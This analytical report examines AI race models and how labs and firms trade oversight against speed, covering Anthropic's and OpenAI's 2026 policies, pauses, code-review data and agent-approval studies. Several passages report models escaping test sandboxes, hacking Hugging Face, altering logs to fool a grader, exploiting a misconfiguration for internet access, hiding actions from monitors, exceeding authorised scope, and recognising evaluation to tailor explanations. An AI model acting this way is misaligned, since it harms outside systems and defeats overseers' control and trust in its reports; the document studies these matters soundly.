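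The disaster drops out because Tan compares leading now with letting a rival lead now. A firm that could wait without being overtaken would compare deploying today with deploying more safely later, and *D* would count again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms wait in this way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, and each can see the other's progress. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

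In this model, danger does restrain firms. If the risk is low, they race at full speed. If it is high, the stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader pauses at some distance above the safe level until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but if the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the safe level, even very fast progress doesn't remove the risk of a race.

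Whether a large danger makes firms spend more on oversight therefore depends on whether they expect rivals to match their restraint. Both models also assume a sudden disaster that the firms themselves would suffer. In the proxy-optimising economy, firms have less to fear from dropping oversight. A grocery chain that stops checking its AI manager doesn't risk its own survival that week, and much of the harm falls on customers, suppliers and the public.

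### Seeing a rival stop

Mutual restraint is possible only if firms can see each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep developing technology until each stops for good. In their model, the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from using what already exists. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

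If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit. A firm can stop at that point because it knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first falls behind in the meantime, and it becomes a stable outcome for both to race until disaster.

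The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival would ever stop. With little trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end, and quicker news can even do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. An endless race between two sensible firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high.

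This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn about one another's capabilities and can't respond to one another's precautions. A laboratory that publishes its test scores and hides its safeguards gives rivals the information that encourages them to take risks and withholds the information that would allow restraint. Publishing safeguards and hiding test scores would be better, though firms can't fully separate the two. In the pacing model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until deployment can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

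### What a few months' delay costs

Many safeguards delay a system's release, which shortens a laboratory's lead. Suppose the best AI systems gain 14 points a year on some index of general ability, and the best freely available models trail them by four months, or 4.7 points. A laboratory that holds back a finished system for three months to check it gives up 3.5 points. Its system is then only 1.2 points ahead of the free models when it is released, and the laboratory has lost three of the four months in which it could have sold something clearly better. If it began two months ahead of its closest rival, it is now a month behind.

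A fixed delay doesn't accumulate. If every system waits three months, the laboratory stays 3.5 points behind where it would have been. But if a safeguard slows the research itself and cuts progress by 10%, the gap widens by 1.4 points a year and reaches 7 points, or six months of progress, after five years.

How much such a gap matters depends on the prize for being early. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against a given rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. Three equal laboratories each have a one-third chance of winning. If one arrives three months late and the others don't slow down, its chance falls to about 29%, and if it arrives a year late, to 17%. Gan's main calculations set the prize at half of the industry's value and divide the rest equally among the laboratories. On that basis, a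 three-month delay reduces the late laboratory's expected earnings by about 7%, and a year's delay reduces them by about 25%, leaving aside the cost of waiting for the money.

A single day's delay could lose a developer the whole prize in a pure winner-take-all race, while a three-month delay might do little harm where customers can easily switch to a later and better model. Gan chose the 2.5 to make three racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, rather than measuring it from the AI industry. That share comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as does the assumption that racing at that speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

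Gan uses these assumptions to calculate how much a month's delay must improve safety before a laboratory will accept it. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%. A racing laboratory would delay for another month only if a month's delay by all three would raise that chance to at least 27.2%. Under a common rule designed to maximise the laboratories' joint profits, a rise to 25.06% would be enough. The racing laboratory requires about 33 times as much reduction in hazard, mostly because a month's delay may let someone else win the prize.

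The demand also rises with the number of competitors. Compared with three laboratories, it is about 40% lower with two and nearly 30% higher with four, if the prize and the other values stay fixed.

### Sharing the prize, or paying for the harm

Firms could bear a greater burden of oversight if they lost less by coming second. In the numerical example based on Tan's equations, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 40% of the system's value, because both thresholds are then 62.5. Firms would deploy only when deployment was worth its risk to them. They could agree to share the value by contract, and a market in which customers buy from several suppliers might have some of the same effect without a contract.

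Another way to raise the cost that competitors will bear is to give each firm a larger private stake in its own safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an extreme case, in which developers choose between a safe process, which is slower and costs more, and an unsafe one, whose risk falls only on those who choose it. Most harms from AI lie somewhere between this and a disaster that everyone shares. A chain whose AI manager cheats customers out of refunds might pay a fine and lose some of those customers, while its rivals lose nothing.

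In Gan's comparison of the two remedies, each of three racing laboratories ordinarily counts only a third of the danger from its own research, because its two rivals bear the rest.

| Situation of the three laboratories | Computing spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize, each counting a third of its own danger | 50% | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, each counting all of its own danger | 3.1% | 33% |
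| No prize for speed, each counting a third of its own danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Either change helps a great deal, because the two pressures reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger gives every advantage of speed more weight relative to that danger. The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on the assumed scenario. For example, if full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize for speed explains much less of the gap between racing and a common rule.

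Liability law could make firms take more of the danger into account. Tan calculates that the suicide region closes if a player is liable for 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. This may work for harms that courts and companies would survive. It is less convincing for the worst disasters, because a firm may reasonably expect that nobody will be left to collect, though Tan maintains that the threat would still deter firms.

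Requiring more safety work reduces risk less than it first appears to, because firms may respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing reserved for safety from 5% to 25% at every laboratory lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the laboratories put all their remaining computing into research and left none for customers. Making each month of safety research 25% more productive would have cut the risk to 63% if the laboratories had kept their old speed, but they sped up and the risk ended at 66%.

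These race models leave out the most ordinary private gain from oversight, that customers may pay more for a system they can rely on. Gan's laboratories earn nothing from serving customers during the race, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* value precautions only because they prevent disaster. A negative tax would also change the result in gradual competition. If checks caught enough bad purchases to make the grocery chain grow 1% faster than its rivals, *t* would be −1%, and the chain would gain about 10% in size relative to its rivals by the time they had grown 10,000-fold.

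## Have AI developers kept safeguards that cost them ground?

Several of the race models predict that laboratories will cut precautions when a rival is close behind. The record of the leading laboratories since 2023 only partly fits that prediction. They have made their written promises depend on what competitors do, but in 2026 two of them stopped some of their training while competitors carried on.

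### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a framework before, and 11 others have adopted similar ones since.

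In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

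This is a step in a race to the bottom. Anthropic took it because of what its rivals might do, when none of them had yet overtaken the company by being careless.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to argue convincingly that not even users backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe with its models. Its own plan for that stage is to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks, without guaranteeing the result. An appendix describes how Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors:

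| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, with delays if necessary |
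| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If Anthropic has several close rivals and even one is careless, the policy requires no delay, although the race models suggest that the danger is greatest in this situation. The promise in the first row resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, whose safety level depends on the size of its lead.

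In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then at version 3.4, still included the appendix on competitors. By then, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that earlier versions also let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, so the original promise was weaker than many people had believed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly.

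OpenAI had added a similar condition a year earlier, in 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, now lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The previous version ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. Under the new version, OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released something similar.

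OpenAI has also apparently failed to keep a promise that had nothing to do with rivals. In 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning very capable AI. It later dissolved the team responsible, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists the computing power as having "never fully materialized". A wiki entry is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI backed out of a commitment that it had chosen and whose cost it could calculate in advance.

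### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the models were taking a test of their hacking skills and believed they would find some of the answers at Hugging Face. They then altered the record of their actions to trick the automated grader. The test score was meant to measure skill, but the models tried to raise it in ways nobody at OpenAI wanted.

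OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while smaller runs, other research and work on products continued.

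OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure for only one part, the monitoring of models during training, testing and internal use. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. This is like the grocery chain running a cheap check on every decision and a full audit on the suspicious ones. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

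OpenAI accepted this substantial running cost even though no law required it to. Before the attack, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The detectors run on every token, so their cost will grow in proportion to the work unless OpenAI finds cheaper ones. So far, the overhead looks closer to linear than to the sublinear overhead Christiano hoped for.

The two-week pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while Anthropic's had exceeded $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out on 3 September, so any ground OpenAI lost to Anthropic or Google during the pause would show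 up only in a later model, where it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training of all its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training.

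OpenAI's lasting handicap is that it now trains its most advanced models on a large collection of stored web pages and on simulated sites instead of the open internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such isolation would be worth the burden for a company that adopted it alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He was referring to cutting data centres off completely, which would mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI chose a less drastic measure and wasn't the only company to act. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change.

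Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in production, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

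OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This probably cost more in sales than either pause. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and some customers might have refused to use it.

### What Anthropic gave up

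The restraint that lost Anthropic the most ground may have begun in the same month that the company dropped its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes the remark. Amodei's estimate is neither independent nor precise, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic gave up months of advantage when its policy no longer clearly obliged it to. Anthropic also had a lead at the time, which is the kind of situation in which the policy's demands are greatest.

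Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that during the summer it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests.

Then, on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it had at the time, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called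 six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has also used the time to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, but Anthropic expects them to make up for only some of the delay. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

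Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best closed American models are just over four months ahead of freely available ones. Six weeks is about a third of that lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google was clearly not slowing its releases, but it can't have gained those results from Anthropic's delay, which had hardly begun. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, and the delay's effect on its products will appear only when the next generation is due.

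Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company had mentioned the delay to investors in an October share prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But rivals can't observe the delay directly, and a postponed training run is easy to hide or invent. This matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can hold back together only if each quickly learns that the other has stopped.

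### Why did they stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI may have held back because their leaders feared a catastrophe, because they feared lawsuits and lost customers, or because they had to respond to an incident that was already public. These motives would lead to different conduct later. A company that fears catastrophe should sometimes stop before anything has gone wrong, and keep its safeguards after the public has lost interest. One that fears liability should be careful about harms that a court or customer can trace to it. One that is mostly managing a scandal will relax once the scandal is over.

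| What stopped | How long | What came before it | Was there already a public incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic's riskier training, summer | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Yes, from July |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September | 11 days | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | Not this one, but the July attack was well known |
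| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | Poor results in internal tests | No new one |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November | At least six weeks | A higher standard that the company set itself | No new one |

Scandal explains the first two rows well but the last two less well, because OpenAI could have released its model without disclosing the test results, and Anthropic could have started training on time. But all five decisions came within five months of the July attack, when journalists and officials were watching both companies closely. The best evidence against the scandal explanation is that Anthropic began holding Mythos back months before the attack.

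Fear of liability could explain nearly everything in the table. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that optimists about AI safety, including President Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make safe products. She also describes financial pressure in the other direction. Companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and to profit from it the laboratories will have to outpace competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper open models.

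The companies' next decisions will help to separate these motives. If OpenAI reconnects its training to the internet once journalists have moved on, the scandal explanation will look more plausible. Fear of catastrophe will look more plausible if Anthropic extends its delay in January while Google is releasing stronger models.

The difference matters for a proxy-optimising economy because the harms in the table were unusually easy to notice. AI systems broke into somebody else's computers, and the owners could complain. When an AI manager neglects refrigerator repairs or makes refunds hard to claim, there may never be a public incident. A developer that restrains itself only after public incidents, or only where it might be sued, would then have little reason to pay for oversight.

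### Asking for company

The leaders of both companies say that they can't stay cautious for long if their competitors don't. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must make AI more capable at a slower pace. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that he feared a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6–12 months. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, he argued, so another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

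Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two require cooperation from rivals or governments, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic would accept a small alignment tax, *T*, on its own, but a large one only if its rivals accepted it too.

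His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. Around the same time, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) found in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives".

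Rivals answered Amodei quickly. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised outside evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

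OpenAI's promise is an example of one company's commitment leading another to follow, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, but evaluators are cheap. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Evaluators may still be worth far more than they cost if they let rivals see one another's restraint, and Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

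The more demanding step drew a different response. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called instead for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

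In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers even Amodei's plan too weak. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would catch up before a US-only slowdown had lasted long enough. If he is right, a six-week delay shows that a company will give up some ground, but is little evidence of whether it would give up enough.

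### Has competition made AI better aligned?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view of competition, arguing that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, described Petri as the first alignment metric that developers could steadily improve on. Over 2025, the scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google also made significant progress, even though their models became more capable.

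Rinehart relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies have to search for safety by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, each correction makes the next one easier, so stopping would keep people from learning how to manage the danger. This reasonably explains why the alignment tax may be negative for some faults. Customers dislike a model that deceives them, and a company that can measure deception can reduce it and sell a better product.

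However, the trend doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart himself calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. The companies may have improved because their researchers cared about alignment and now had a tool to measure it. When developers train and select models to improve a score, the score can also rise or fall without a change in what it is meant to measure.

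Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model began to recognise when researchers were studying it and to change its explanations to suit them. This makes the improvement harder to trust than the two percentages suggest. It may still be genuine, since OpenAI also found that Astra had trouble hiding its reasoning on complex tasks.

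Rinehart wrote in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and left open whether corrections could keep pace with capability. Wildavsky's approach works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from. The July attack was such a mistake, and OpenAI responded by improving its monitoring, but also by stopping training for two weeks. That pause is closer to the caution Rinehart wanted to avoid than to a continued search.

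Amodei gives a different explanation of how competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone chooses a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he claims, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, skilled workers raise *W*, the cost that a firm is willing to bear, because a careless firm has to do without them. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, even though Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

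### Who gains from the rules?

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower race. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing suspicious because cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Von Thun and Loke both thought the companies' safety concerns were also real.

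A company can easily have both public-spirited and self-interested reasons to call for a safety law. If careful oversight adds 20% to its costs, a law that requires the same oversight from every rival protects the public and removes the company's disadvantage. Self-interest alone explains a call for such a law, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic would delay its own model before any law exists, unless the delay is meant mainly to make the call more convincing.

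Who gains also depends on the rule. A compulsory wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would most hurt whichever company is closest to automating its research, which may well be Anthropic. Compulsory audits are harder on small firms, because a bill of $200 million a year hardly matters to Anthropic but would ruin most start-ups. In its policy of February 2026, Anthropic asked regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, isn't reassured by rules that apply only to the largest laboratories. Freedom Bunker reports that he expects those laboratories to write the rules and shut others out.

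## Do businesses keep checking AI when checking slows them down?

Journalists and officials closely watch the few leading AI laboratories. But if AI takes over work throughout the economy, the firms that use it will pay for most of the oversight, and few outsiders will ask how carefully a grocery chain, for example, checks its AI manager. Software firms offer the best early evidence of whether businesses will keep checking AI, because programmers have handed more work to AI agents than people in most other jobs have.

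### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure progress by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

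The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, and merged requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold. The researchers attributed only part of this rise to AI, a 1.46-fold increase, after comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Developers chose when to start using AI, which may have skewed this estimate. The engineers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller requests, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61.

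The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mostly by relying on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

With 3.1 times as many requests, these shares mean that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Human oversight grew, but more slowly than the work. Christiano hoped for a cost that grows this way, provided the oversight stays as good as before.

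Careful review slowed the company down. After their first human review, AI-written requests took about 20% longer to merge than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. But the company's overall delays shrank in 2026 because it sent a smaller share of requests through careful review.

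### What merge and revert rates can show

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of review quality, because the company may accept the same share as before if developers submit worse code and reviewers become more lenient.

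Reverts are more informative because they happen after the code has gone into use, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Let *d* be the share of accepted changes with a serious fault, and *q* the chance that somebody soon notices the fault and reverts the change. The revert rate is *d* × *q*. It is 1% if 2% of changes are faulty and people catch half of them, and still 1% if faults double to 4% and people catch only a quarter. Less human review could plausibly change both numbers in this way, since people who haven't read the code are less likely to spot its faults.

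He and colleagues also checked how often developers had to repair their own work. In the week after an AI-written request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code than after other requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The data don't show whether a fix concerned the code from the earlier request.

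This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change safely. The company's target, the number of merged requests, was also a proxy. It rose equally whether or not a person had read the requests, so an executive who looked only at that number would not have known that review had changed.

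The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains were probably larger than most firms could expect. The pressure came from an internal target, and the study doesn't measure how much competition from rivals contributed to that pressure.

### Approving without reading

Programmers also decide how closely to watch an AI agent while it works. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, originally asked users by default to approve each action. A study Anthropic published in February 2026, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

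Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction. Anthropic's explanation is that a beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their rate was nearly double that of beginners, but they still didn't interrupt 91% of turns. If a turn contains ten actions, about the average in a later Anthropic study, experienced users interrupted about once in 110 actions and beginners once in 200.

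Whether this is a loss of oversight depends on how much oversight the approvals provided. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests they provided very little. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, gave them programming work, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

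| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 937 (89%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that people stopped only six commands that the automatic check allowed. Asking a person as well would have stopped about half a percentage point more of the dangerous commands. The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

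Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since business users who adopted the check produced about 25% more pull requests. The testers also risked less than programmers working on their own systems. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This also favors the automatic check, but a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

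The automatic check examines every action (*f* = 100% in the audit formula) at a very low cost per action (*k*), and Anthropic no longer charges these users for it. A firm that replaces human approval with this check saves its programmers time and probably gets better protection against destructive commands, so the alignment tax for this kind of fault may well be negative.

### Abandoned or better aimed?

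People do seem to pay attention to some of what the agent proposes. Users who approve 97% of Claude Code's individual actions reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who studies the plan and skips the individual commands is probably overseeing the agent better than one who automatically approves every command.

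This is a good defence of automatic approval, but it covers only part of what happened at the software company. The share of requests with a written human comment nearly halved there, and reviewing finished code is one of the points where a person can check whether the change does what the company wanted. AI reviewers may have checked this just as well, but merge and revert rates can't show whether they did.

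Anthropic's automatic check is meant to block a narrower set of actions: those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It would probably stop the grocery chain's AI manager from deleting the customer database, but not from hiding the refund button, because that is reversible, destroys nothing and stays within the chain's own website.

### What firms say they do

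Surveys cover more industries, but they rely on what people report and seldom measure how well anyone checks. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 people working in fields such as computer auditing, security and privacy. Only 36% said that people at their organisation approve most AI actions beforehand. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that people step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know.

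Reviewing only a sample of an AI's work afterwards can be responsible, because even a modest random sample can reveal a common fault with little work. But it helps only if the firm can then stop the system. In an ISACA survey, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% worked for an organisation with a documented and regularly tested way to shut AI down or override it. The respondents' jobs involve controlling computer systems, so managers who simply use AI may know even less.

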